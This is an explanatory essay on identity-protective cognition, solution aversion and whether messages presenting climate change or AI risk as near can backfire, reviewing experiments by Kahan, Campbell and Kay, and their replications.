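# Identity-protective cognition, solution aversion and the claim that messages about near threats backfire

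## What it means for a message about a near threat to backfire

People who campaign about slow or unfamiliar dangers, mainly climate change and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), often try to win attention by presenting the danger as close to home. A proximity message presents a threat as near in time, in place or to people like the reader; researchers also call this practice proximizing. Critics argue that it can backfire because people reject threats that challenge the position of a group they belong to (identity-protective cognition) or whose remedies they dislike (solution aversion), and presenting such a threat as near gives them more reason to reject it. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change, and whether the objection also applies to AI is a separate question.

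### Near and distant versions of a threat

*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) provides a clean example. The study gave psychology students at a British university two texts about the causes and consequences of climate change. One text referred three times to the "UK" where the other used "all over the world", "across the globe" or "the planet".

A message about a near threat from AI might warn that software will take over junior office jobs in the reader's town within two years, while a message about a distant threat might warn that AI could someday end the human species. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners, tested messages about jobs and children alongside messages about extinction. Political scientists at the University of Zurich similarly showed some participants headlines about AI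 as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about harms it already causes.

The AI pairs change more than distance, though. Losing a job and dying with everyone else are different harms with different remedies, so readers may be responding to the harm rather than its nearness. A message can also make extinction near in time by putting it five years away. Climate studies can have the same flaw of changing the harm along with its distance. Brügger, Morton and Dessai point this out in an experiment by Scannell and Gifford, which used a poster about sea-level rise in general and other posters about forest fires, beetle infestations or rising seas in the participants' area.

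In psychology, psychological distance is the sense of how close something is to oneself, here and now. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (Zhang, Xu and McCauley, 2025) lists four dimensions: space, time, social distance (whether the event affects people like oneself) and hypothetical distance (how probable it seems). A proximity message is meant to reduce spatial, temporal or social distance. Probability is worth treating separately, especially for AI, because someone who dismisses a warning about extinction may think extinction is unlikely rather than far off.

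Communicators expect a near threat to raise concern because a local, imminent harm is easier to picture and seems to matter more to people's own lives. A feeling of personal risk can also move people to act, as Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) explain in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*. Writing about AI, Trippenbach and colleagues add that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves and judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind.

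Researchers disagree about that expectation, even leaving backfire aside. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries that supports it. In that study, an intervention to reduce psychological distance did more than any of ten others to raise belief that climate change threatens society. But van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that reducing distance does not reliably increase climate action.

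Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues note in *Going the distance* (2024) that experimental attempts often do little to make climate change feel closer. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 472 Texans, sense of distance did not differ significantly between people who read about local impacts and people who read about remote ones. A message that doesn't make the threat feel near is a poor test of how people respond to near threats.

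### Four things a message can do to two groups

A message backfires when it moves a group away from the view it supports, compared with people who saw no message. Researchers also use the term "boomerang effect", which *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012) defines as a result opposite to the one the sender intended. The effect can occur in only part of an audience. In one of the paper's examples, appeals to save energy led households that were already very efficient to use more energy.

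Polarization is a different thing, a widening of the gap between groups. It can happen without any backfire, and a small invented example shows how. Take two groups of equal size and ask everyone how worried they are about some threat, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a message, Group A averages 70 and Group B averages 40. Four things might happen when both groups read one:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Overall average |
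|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 70 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Parallel gain | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| Polarization without backfire | 80 | 42 | 38 | 61 |
| Backfire in one group | 75 | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Convergence | 72 | 50 | 22 | 61 |

In the backfire row, Group A's gain of five points cancels Group B's loss of five, so the overall average stays at 55. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the message had no effect, even though it moved both groups. The changes cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If Group A made up two thirds of the public, the same changes would raise the average from 60 to almost 62, and the message would look modestly successful even though it had backfired with the other third.

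An average can also mislead because it doesn't show whether the groups moved apart or closer together. Polarization without backfire and convergence both end at an average of 61, but the groups end up eight points further apart in the first case and eight points closer together in the second.

The gap between the groups doesn't reliably show whether a message backfired either. It is 38 points after polarization without backfire and 40 after a backfire, which would be hard to tell apart in a real survey, yet Group B is a little more worried in the first case and clearly less worried in the second. So a message can polarize people while moving everyone in the direction the sender wanted. A backfire can even shrink the gap. If Group A fell from 70 to 60 and Group B didn't change, the groups would be closer than before only because Group A had become less worried.

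Real data can show the pattern in the backfire row. Hart and Nisbet found that a climate news story had no average effect on support for climate policy, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart. However, the Republicans who turned against the policies had read about distant victims, not near ones.

They measured support for policies, whereas the example above uses concern. Concern need not change along with policy support or with willingness to act. Brügger and colleagues' 2015 article describes a survey in which people who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it, while people who saw it as a distant threat were more motivated to do something. A claim that a message backfired is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the group and the outcome.

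### What an experiment needs to show a backfire

The "no message" row in the table is the hardest to obtain, because the same person can't both read a message and not read it. Experimenters therefore randomly assign some people to a control group, which sees no message or one on an unrelated subject. Because the assignment is random, the control group's answers show roughly what the readers would have said without the message.

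A study without a baseline can still rank messages. Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take action. The resulting ranking cannot show whether a message backfires, because a message at the bottom may still raise concern a little, and a message at the top may put some group off.

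Comparing a near message with a distant one also can't show by itself whether the near message backfired. Suppose Group B starts at 40, and scores 44 after the near message and 50 after the distant one. The near message did worse, but neither backfired. Scannell and Gifford, by contrast, compared local and global posters each with a control group, but not with each other.

The most complete design has three groups. In an experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, residents of Vermont read about a flood in Vermont, read about one in Pakistan, or received no information. People who put more weight on their own success and enjoyment were less willing to act for the environment after the local story than after the distant story or no story. People who put more weight on the welfare of others and of nature reported stronger intentions to act whichever version they read.

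This is an example of moderation, which means that a message affects different groups differently. Researchers test for moderation as a statistical interaction. They calculate the message's effect in each group, subtract one from the other, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In the invented example, the effects are +5 and −5 when the message backfires, a difference of 10, and +10 and +2 when it polarizes without backfiring, a difference of 8. Both are moderation, so a significant interaction does not by itself show that a message backfired. The message backfired only if Group B members who received it scored lower than Group B members in the control group.

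Moderation is also harder to detect than an average effect. When participants are split into two equal groups, each group's estimate is noisier because it uses half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their noise. The difference between the effects therefore has twice the margin of error of the average effect. Since margins of error shrink only with the square root of the number of participants, an experiment needs about four times as many people to measure the difference equally well. A small study that reports no moderation may have had too few participants to detect it, and a striking interaction in a small study warrants further scrutiny.

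Studies also use different scales, such as 1 to 7 or 0 to 100, so researchers often compare their effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the concern scores above had a standard deviation of 25 points, Group B's five-point fall would equal 0.2 standard deviations.

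In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in a possible future, with either a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training grants or a cyberattack on satellites. They felt closer to the issue than people who read an expert-written story on the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. On a bell curve, 0.36 means that the average participant who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of those who read the expert's.

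Testing for a backfire requires a comparison with people who have seen nothing on the topic. Compared with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, the effects on closeness were 0.80 and 0.90. Prior familiarity also moderated the effect. In the science-funding experiment, closeness rose by 1.09 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and by 0.52 among the rest. Closeness rose in both groups, so neither showed a backfire.

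Feeling close to an issue did not always change people's opinions about it. Attitudes to satellite security shifted by 0.67 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, but attitudes to science funding shifted by only 0.10, too little to distinguish from zero.

### The objection as an argument

The case against proximity messages about AI risk needs four premises:

1. People resist threats that endanger their group standing or their values.
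2. Nearness strengthens that resistance.
3. The resistance outweighs the added concern.
4. AI risk has the group meaning, or the disliked remedies, that trigger the resistance.

If all four premises hold, a message that presents AI risk as near will leave at least some groups less worried than if they had read nothing. Any one premise can fail without the others, so each is tested below against its own evidence.

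Much of the dispute is about the second premise, because psychological theory gives reasons both for and against it. Zhang and colleagues argue that people think harder and more analytically about near events, which gives them more opportunity for motivated scepticism, so messages about near threats can provoke a backlash when they clash with a reader's worldview. But construal level theory, an account of how distance changes the way people picture things, holds that people judge distant matters by their broad values and near ones by concrete particulars such as cost and convenience. If so, people might rely less on their values when a threat is near.

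The third premise is that resistance takes away more concern than the message adds. In the earlier example, Group B's concern was 40 without a message. If a near message adds 8 points by making the threat feel relevant and resistance takes away 6, Group B ends at 42, the figure used for polarization without backfire. If resistance takes away 13, it ends at 35. People resist in both cases, but the message lowers their concern only in the second. Someone can therefore accept the first two premises and still reject the objection.

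We can blame nearness in particular only if Group B ends up below both the people who read nothing and the people who read a distant version of the same message. If the distant version also lowers Group B to 35, the topic itself is putting people off, and presenting it as more distant will not help.

How far climate research applies to AI depends on the fourth premise. American opinion on climate change had already split along party lines when researchers ran many of these experiments. Hart and Nisbet cite figures showing that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures grew from 16 percentage points in 2003 to 29 in 2008. A backfire that depends on such a split would carry over to AI only where AI risk has taken on a similar partisan meaning, or where a message ties it to a remedy the audience already dislikes.

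## How identity-protective cognition works

The premise that people resist threats to their group's standing comes mainly from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and the psychologists who worked with him. They combined a psychological account of how wishes affect reasoning with an anthropological account of why communities differ in what they fear.

### Where the idea came from

The psychology goes back to social psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 article *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem respectable to them. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) follow Kunda in distinguishing accuracy goals (wanting the right answer) from directional goals (wanting a particular answer). The same person can have both, and researchers usually speak of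 motivated reasoning only when the directional goal prevails.

Kunda thought that almost any wish could supply a directional goal. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy but wants to keep enjoying it. She may also be defending her image of herself as a coffee drinker. On this view, people reason more defensively about a belief the more central it is to their sense of who they are. Hutmacher and colleagues find this plausible but want more research, partly because some experiments have found similar biases in simple learning tasks unrelated to identity.

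The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied the other half of the explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982). No community can worry about every danger, and they argued that people pick out the dangers that help to justify their own way of organizing society. People who want markets left alone have a reason to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would strengthen the case for regulating industry. People who see commerce as a source of inequality have a reason to believe in them. This cultural theory of risk explains why a belief would suit a community, but not how individual members come to hold it. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition uses motivated reasoning to explain how they do.

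On the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan traces the work to a dispute with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about ten years earlier. Sunstein had blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking, and wanted to give more power to expert agencies shielded from politics. Kahan came to think that people who reasoned well could still disagree about the facts if their groups disagreed.

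His group measures people's views of how society should be ordered by asking how much they agree with a series of statements. The answers place each person on two scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People at the hierarchical end tend to agree that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, while people at the egalitarian end tend to agree that society would be better off if wealth were spread more equally. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists tend to agree that the government interferes too much in everyday life, while communitarians tend to agree that the government sometimes has to pass laws to stop people from hurting themselves.

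Because the scales are separate, a person can be hierarchical and communitarian, or egalitarian and individualist. But most disputes over environmental and technological risks set hierarchical individualists against egalitarian communitarians, according to *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The first group leans Republican and the second Democratic, yet people with strong worldviews are often not strong partisans, so a survey that records only party may miss some of the division.

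### Why someone might protect a mistaken belief

An estate agent in a conservative American town may have customers, friends and fellow churchgoers who mostly think that climate change is exaggerated, and who treat the opposite opinion as a sign that someone belongs to the other side. If she announces that climate change is a serious danger, she may lose friends, trust and some of her business. Wrongly dismissing the danger does her almost no harm, because her vote and her driving have too little effect to change climate policy or the climate, so she will face the same floods and heatwaves whatever she believes.

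Kahan and colleagues argue that people in her position come to handle evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing, usually without noticing. She may read more of what supports the town's view, remember it better, and look harder for faults in anything that contradicts it. She can do this without understanding climate science, as long as she knows what the people around her think, which most of us pick up easily.

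An experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues, described by Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, illustrates selective crediting. Participants read a forecast that a law letting citizens carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People less favourable to guns tended to think the low numbers were most likely, while gun supporters leaned towards the middle or top of the range. In a follow-up study, a graphic showing that the middle values were most likely made this difference much smaller.

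Kahan describes the process in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) explain in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* The rule multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

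Suppose the estate agent starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, that climate change seriously threatens her town, and reads a report that should have a likelihood ratio of 8. Her odds should become 8 to 4, or 67 percent. If she is protecting her identity, she might give the report a ratio of only 2 and end up at 2 to 4, or 33 percent. If she gives it no weight, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 20 percent.

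Someone who discounts a message completely stays as worried as she was before, so discounting alone can't make a message backfire. The estate agent would become less worried only if she treated the report as evidence against the danger, with a ratio below 1, or if it led her to think of counterarguments she wouldn't otherwise have considered. A ratio of one half would lower her estimate to 11 percent. Kahan's theory allows for backfiring but doesn't require it.

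Identity-protective cognition can look like confirmation bias, in which a person discounts a report because it contradicts what she already believes. In identity-protective cognition, loyalty to her group explains both her earlier belief and her low opinion of the report. The two are hard to tell apart because people's existing beliefs usually match their politics.

Kahan and colleagues think it can be rational for one person to treat evidence in a way that protects her identity, but disastrous for a whole society to do so. For example, suppose a million people would each gain 50 points of welfare if they all accepted that a danger was real and the government acted on it, with the gain proportional to the number who accept it. One person who changes her mind adds a millionth of that, 0.00005 points, to her own welfare and might lose 10 points in friendships and business, so she keeps her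 old belief. If everyone makes the same choice, nobody gains the 50 points. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it.

The argument depends on errors doing little harm to the individual, but sometimes they do serious harm. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point to scepticism about covid vaccines, which became a sign of membership in some conservative American groups even though people who refused the vaccine risked death. They think the example casts doubt on the idea that protecting one's identity is always rational in practical terms.

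Kahan's reasoning implies that a reader should be less inclined to resist a message about a near threat than one about a distant threat, at least where she can do something to protect herself. If she learns that her own street is likely to flood, she can buy insurance or move, so a mistake about the street may harm her far more than a mistake about the average temperature of the planet. The vaccine example suggests that some people will hold on to a belief that signals their group membership even when being wrong could harm them.

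### The surveys of 2007 and 2012

White men in the United States rate many risks lower than women and minorities do, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Kahan and four colleagues offered an explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), based on a survey of about 1,800 Americans. They found that the low ratings came disproportionately from white men with hierarchical and individualistic worldviews, who were especially unworried about environmental dangers and guns. Egalitarian white men were more worried, so being white and male was not enough to explain the pattern.

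Kahan and his colleagues concluded that hierarchical and individualistic white men were defending activities that their standing in their communities depended on. This conclusion fits the data, but the survey recorded worldviews and fears at the same time, so it can't show which shaped the other.

Another survey by Kahan's group, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), covered 1,540 American adults. It tested the common idea that people disagree about climate change because many don't understand the science. If so, people who knew more science and were better with numbers should have been more worried and closer to agreement. On average they were slightly less worried. Kahan reports on the Cultural Cognition Project website that they were also the most divided, over both climate change and nuclear power. Egalitarian communitarians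 with higher scores were more concerned about climate change than those with lower scores, while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were less concerned.

Nobody in that survey read a message, so the wider gap among high scorers is not direct evidence about backfire. Kahan attributed the gap to people with greater skill using it to defend what their group believes. But people who know a lot of science may also follow politics more closely and know their own side's arguments better. That could also widen the gap, and an experiment is needed to separate the two explanations.

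### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They first used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Then they showed everyone the results of a fictional study and asked what it had found.

Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. The table below illustrates this kind of problem with example figures from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

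| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts. They may look along the top row and conclude that the cream works because 223 users got better and only 75 got worse. Or they may look down the first column and conclude the same because 223 is more than 107. Either way, they overlook that far more people used the cream than went without it. The right comparison is between proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 got better, or 75 percent. Of the 128 who didn't, 107 got better, or 84 percent. People who used the cream were therefore more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

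Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half of these participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream helped.

The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime. The rows showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns showed how many had less crime and how many had more. With 223 and 107 under "less crime", the shortcuts lead to the conclusion that the ban works, but crime was actually more likely to rise in cities with a ban. Swapping the column headings reverses both the shortcut answer and the correct one.

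Kahan's group could use this design to compare two predictions. If people misread evidence because they lack skill, the most numerate participants should find the right answer whether or not it suits their politics. If people are protecting their identities, skilled participants should do the harder calculation mainly when the shortcut gives an answer they dislike. A numerate Republican who saw the version just described would notice that the shortcut favoured the ban and keep working until she found the correct, more welcome answer, while a numerate Democrat would accept the shortcut's answer and stop.

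Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, 75 percent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, and Democrats and Republicans of similar numeracy did about equally well. When it was about a gun ban, 57 percent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Among people with low numeracy, who had solved three problems on the numeracy test, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it on this version than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people who had solved seven, the gap was 45 points.

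The extra 20 points are the evidence that skill widens the division. Their margin of error is 16 points either way, so the true figure could be as low as 4. Only about 110 participants were in the top tenth. If they were evenly divided among the four versions of the problem and the two political camps, each combination had about 14 people. The researchers estimated the gap by fitting a statistical model to the whole sample. This makes better use of the data, but the estimate then depends on the model being accurate for the most numerate people.

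Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept the result for the sake of argument but question what it means. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence the wrong weight to serve a goal other than truth. The numerate Republican in the example gave the table the correct weight once she had done the calculation. The numerate Democrat made an ordinary mistake and had no wish to look for it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that politics affected people's motive to keep reasoning, but that the experiment shows no motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense.

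The distinction affects what a communicator should do, although someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with biased beliefs either way. If people stop early because the full calculation is hard work, a clearer presentation might help. It is less likely to help if they have calculated correctly and refuse to accept the answer.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics influenced how people read such data, but did not find that numeracy strengthened this influence. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) website questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters replied that year that rumours of "nonreplication" were greatly exaggerated. According to *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*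 (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), they argued that detecting the effect takes a large sample that represents typical Americans well, and that replications with small convenience samples might have failed for that reason. This requirement is reasonable because the effect depends so much on a small, highly numerate minority.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis plan before collecting data and did not clearly reproduce the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues count the result as mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list it among the studies that found no such effect. By Stagnaro and colleagues' count, one independent team had reproduced the original finding (in Australia), six studies had failed to, and three had mixed results.

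Stagnaro and colleagues then tried to address Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel designed to represent the country, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by practically the same margin whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, among the more numerate half. Only about 470 people read about gun control, so this difference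 between the halves may be due to chance, but the finding across all five topics is much harder to dismiss.

Climate change was not among those topics. The 2024 study *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people judged fictional climate research in line with their attitudes, but it was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed that bias.

More recent work by Gustafsson and colleagues suggests that the bias depends heavily on how difficult the task is. They gave British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism, and showed each person the same table twice. Explaining how to do the calculation the second time reduced the bias only slightly. In another experiment they supplied the percentages, and the bias shrank substantially. People seem to fall back on what they already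 believe when working out the answer takes effort, and to accept an unwelcome answer more readily when they are given it. However, the participants only had to say what the table showed, and someone can read a percentage correctly but still think the study was wrong.

The replications support the claim that groups read the same evidence differently, but not the claim that skill widens the difference. The correlation in the 2012 survey still holds, but Kahan's explanation of it has lost its best experimental support. Someone writing about a near threat therefore has little reason to expect well-informed readers to be the most resistant.

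The difference between groups may come from people's existing beliefs rather than from protecting an identity. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people's opinions in advance and found that they were about 6 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted what they already believed. Adjusting for those beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. That counts in favour of Kahan's theory, although one question about a policy is a rough measure of everything a person believes about it. Kahan's own experiment also contains a hint that existing beliefs can distort people's reading without any partisan motive. A participant with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the data linked the ban to rising crime, and Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. The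 difference between groups could also arise because people discount messages from sources they have reason to distrust.

### The belief must already mark a group

Kahan's theory predicts that people will resist unwelcome facts when the question has become a symbol of group identity, and Kahan and colleagues say that very few factual questions ever do. Americans do not divide by group over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous, and in such cases people at every level of scientific understanding generally accept the best evidence. The estate agent would lose nothing by changing her mind about a danger if her neighbours attached no meaning to her opinion of it.

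Whether a belief marks group membership also depends on the place. Hutmacher and colleagues note that gun regulation sharply divides American parties but is much less polarized in many other countries. The same warning about guns could therefore threaten a reader's standing in their group in Texas but not elsewhere. A difference of opinion between two groups doesn't by itself show that the opinion marks membership. Farmers and office workers may disagree about drought because they have seen different things, without anyone thinking less of a farmer who agrees with the office workers.

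Political conflict over a subject also doesn't guarantee that people will read evidence about it in a partisan way. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave number problems about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and other covid topics to Democrats and Republicans in a sample of 1,114 people. The two parties did almost equally well whichever conclusion the correct answer supported. This result is hard for the theory to explain, because Americans had argued bitterly about several of these measures along party lines. Perhaps people were more careful because a mistake about covid could hurt them, but the experiment did not test that.

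People's views on a new danger may not yet signal which group they belong to. Kahan and colleagues think that such a link can develop through deliberate political strategy or by accident, and a campaign could contribute by presenting the danger as one party's political cause. In an experiment by Kahan's group, people divided along cultural lines over nanotechnology after reading about its risks and benefits, though most had known little about it. So people may resist a message about a danger even when the danger is unfamiliar. But the theory predicts that a group will resist a message about a near threat only if members who accepted it would lose standing with the others, and that has to be shown.

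## How solution aversion works

People can have a reason to doubt a danger even when nobody around them cares what they believe. Suppose the owner of a small trucking firm thinks that high taxes and detailed regulations are unjust. She reads that climate change threatens her region and that the solution is a fuel tax. Her neighbours don't care what she believes about climate change, and she has nothing against climate scientists. But a more serious danger would strengthen the case for a tax she opposes, so she has a reason to doubt that the danger is serious.

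Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the remedy attached to it. The term comes from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), a paper by two researchers at Duke University. Campbell and Kay agreed with earlier researchers that scepticism about science is often motivated, but they thought the motive might have little to do with the problem itself. HuffPost (2014) quotes them as saying that denial can come from "fear of the specific solutions associated with that problem".

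### From a disliked remedy to a doubted threat

In this explanation, a threat implies a remedy that conflicts with something the reader values, and doubting the threat removes the need for the remedy. The reader reasons backwards, from what she would have to accept to what she believes is happening. Cass Sunstein compared problems and remedies to diagnoses and treatments in the *Bangor Daily News* column *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). A patient may hope the doctor is wrong because the treatment is unpleasant, but that unpleasantness is not evidence that the patient is healthy.

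The trucking firm's owner could accept the threat and still oppose the tax, but then she would have to put up with the danger, find another remedy or compromise on her principles. If she decides that scientists have exaggerated the danger, she can oppose the tax without feeling that she is leaving her region unprotected.

Solution aversion should be weak when a person knows of another remedy that she finds acceptable, because she then has less reason to doubt the threat. It should also be weak when the danger has already done her visible harm, because she will struggle to find a respectable reason for doubting it.

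A message can provoke solution aversion without mentioning a remedy, because readers may think of one themselves. The usual proposals for dealing with climate change involve government intervention, which Rode and Ditto (2021) point out conflicts with a conservative preference for small government. Someone who has heard about carbon taxes for 20 years may think of them as soon as she reads about rising seas.

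Rode and Ditto also describe a more direct conflict, in which climate change threatens to disrupt the existing social arrangements that conservatives tend to support. A reader who resists for that reason is reacting to the threat itself, so a more appealing solution might not help.

### What Campbell and Kay tested

Campbell and Kay ran four studies, one correlational and three experimental. Correlational evidence can show that people who doubt climate science also dislike the usual remedies, but the doubt could be causing the dislike, since someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will naturally object to paying for its remedy. The experiments address this by changing the remedy while keeping the threat the same.

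In their best-known experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. They then evaluated a proposed policy. For some participants, the policy emphasized a carbon tax or some other government regulation. For others, it emphasized the free market, for example through innovative green technology.

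When the remedy was regulation, 22 percent of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 percent when the remedy was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

These figures do not measure the share of Republicans who believed in climate change, because a Republican who expected 3.0 degrees of warming counted as disagreeing with the statement, just like one who expected none. If many people lowered their estimates from 3.2 to 3.0 degrees, the percentage would fall steeply even though their opinions had hardly changed. Sunstein's column instead gives 17 and 64 percent for Republicans, which match a separate, three-part measure of belief.

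The difference between 22 and 55 percent is also imprecise. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if this experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have read about each remedy. The difference of 33 percentage points would then have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true difference could be as small as 14 points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

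A more important limitation for the question of backfire is that comparing two remedies can't show what Republicans would have believed if they had read about neither. Suppose half of them would have accepted the statement with no remedy attached. Regulation would then have lowered acceptance by 28 points and the free market would have raised it by 5, so most of the difference would come from dislike of regulation. But if only a quarter would have accepted it, regulation would have lowered acceptance by 3 points and the free market would have raised it by 30, so most of the difference would come from enthusiasm for the free market.

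In another experiment, this one about air pollution that damages the lungs, Campbell and Kay again concluded that the remedy affected people's belief in the problem. Air pollution is nearer to most people than a century of warming, so solution aversion does not seem to depend on the threat being remote. But the two threats differ in too many other ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of distance.

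The last experiment was about crime, where the familiar remedies can offend liberals. Participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws presented as the remedy. When the remedy was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This result weakens the suggestion that conservatives are more hostile to science, or more prone to denial, than everyone else. Democrats' answers about warming may have stayed steady only because neither climate remedy offended them.

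### Nuclear power and geoengineering

In an earlier experiment, reported in 2007, Kahan's group gave people a newspaper article about a scientific report on climate change. Every version of the article described the same findings, but one called for tighter pollution controls and another for more nuclear power. Hierarchical and individualistic readers were less inclined to dismiss the findings when the article recommended nuclear power.

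As a baseline, some people in this experiment read no article. Hierarchical and individualistic people who read the version about pollution controls were more sceptical than similar people in the baseline group, which is a backfire in the full sense. The remedy probably contributed, since people with the same outlook were more receptive when the same findings were presented with nuclear power as the remedy.

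Kahan attributed the result to the cultural meaning of the remedies. Nuclear power suggests industry and human mastery of nature, which hierarchical individualists admire, so they do not read an article recommending it as an attack on people like them. In Campbell and Kay's simpler explanation, these readers objected less to nuclear power than to pollution controls. Both theories predict this result, so a test between them would need a remedy that readers like but their group dislikes, or the reverse.

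*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants judged the validity of the same climate research, but the researchers gave them different information about possible remedies. One remedy was geoengineering, which means large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. People with opposing worldviews disagreed less about the research when they knew that geoengineering might supplement cuts in carbon dioxide emissions.

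A welcome remedy might have the opposite drawback, making people relax because a technical fix seems available. Opponents of geoengineering research have used this argument, and the Cultural Cognition Project blames it for the postponement of a very basic British experiment with a water hose on a helium balloon. But in an earlier version of the paper (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012), people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group. Neither result shows how much the most sceptical readers' views changed.

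Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, argues that the experiment's premise was mistaken and that it did not show the reduction in polarization that Kahan and colleagues claimed. Even if Kahan and colleagues are right, their finding supports offering geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts, which is how the participants heard about it, but does not show that sceptics would come to accept emission cuts.

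### Covid, personal costs and issues without a party

Another team adapted Campbell and Kay's method to covid in September 2020. They showed 438 Americans, about half of them Republican or Republican-leaning, one of two one-minute videos. One video emphasized strict government policy as the way to deal with the pandemic, and the other emphasized market competition. Neither recommended a specific measure, so that views on masks, for example, would not decide the result. Both ended with the same expert projections of US deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for each scenario.

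Conservatives and strong supporters of free markets tended to give higher estimates of deaths after the video about markets, while liberals' estimates did not differ significantly between the videos. If conservatives had simply thought that market competition would work better, they should have expected fewer deaths after that video, so the result fits solution aversion.

The pattern appeared in only two of four tests, though, which is weaker support for the theory than finding it in all four. Political ideology changed the effect of the videos only on estimates for the scenario where people followed the guidelines, while support for free markets changed it only for the scenario where they didn't. The theory gives no obvious reason for this split.

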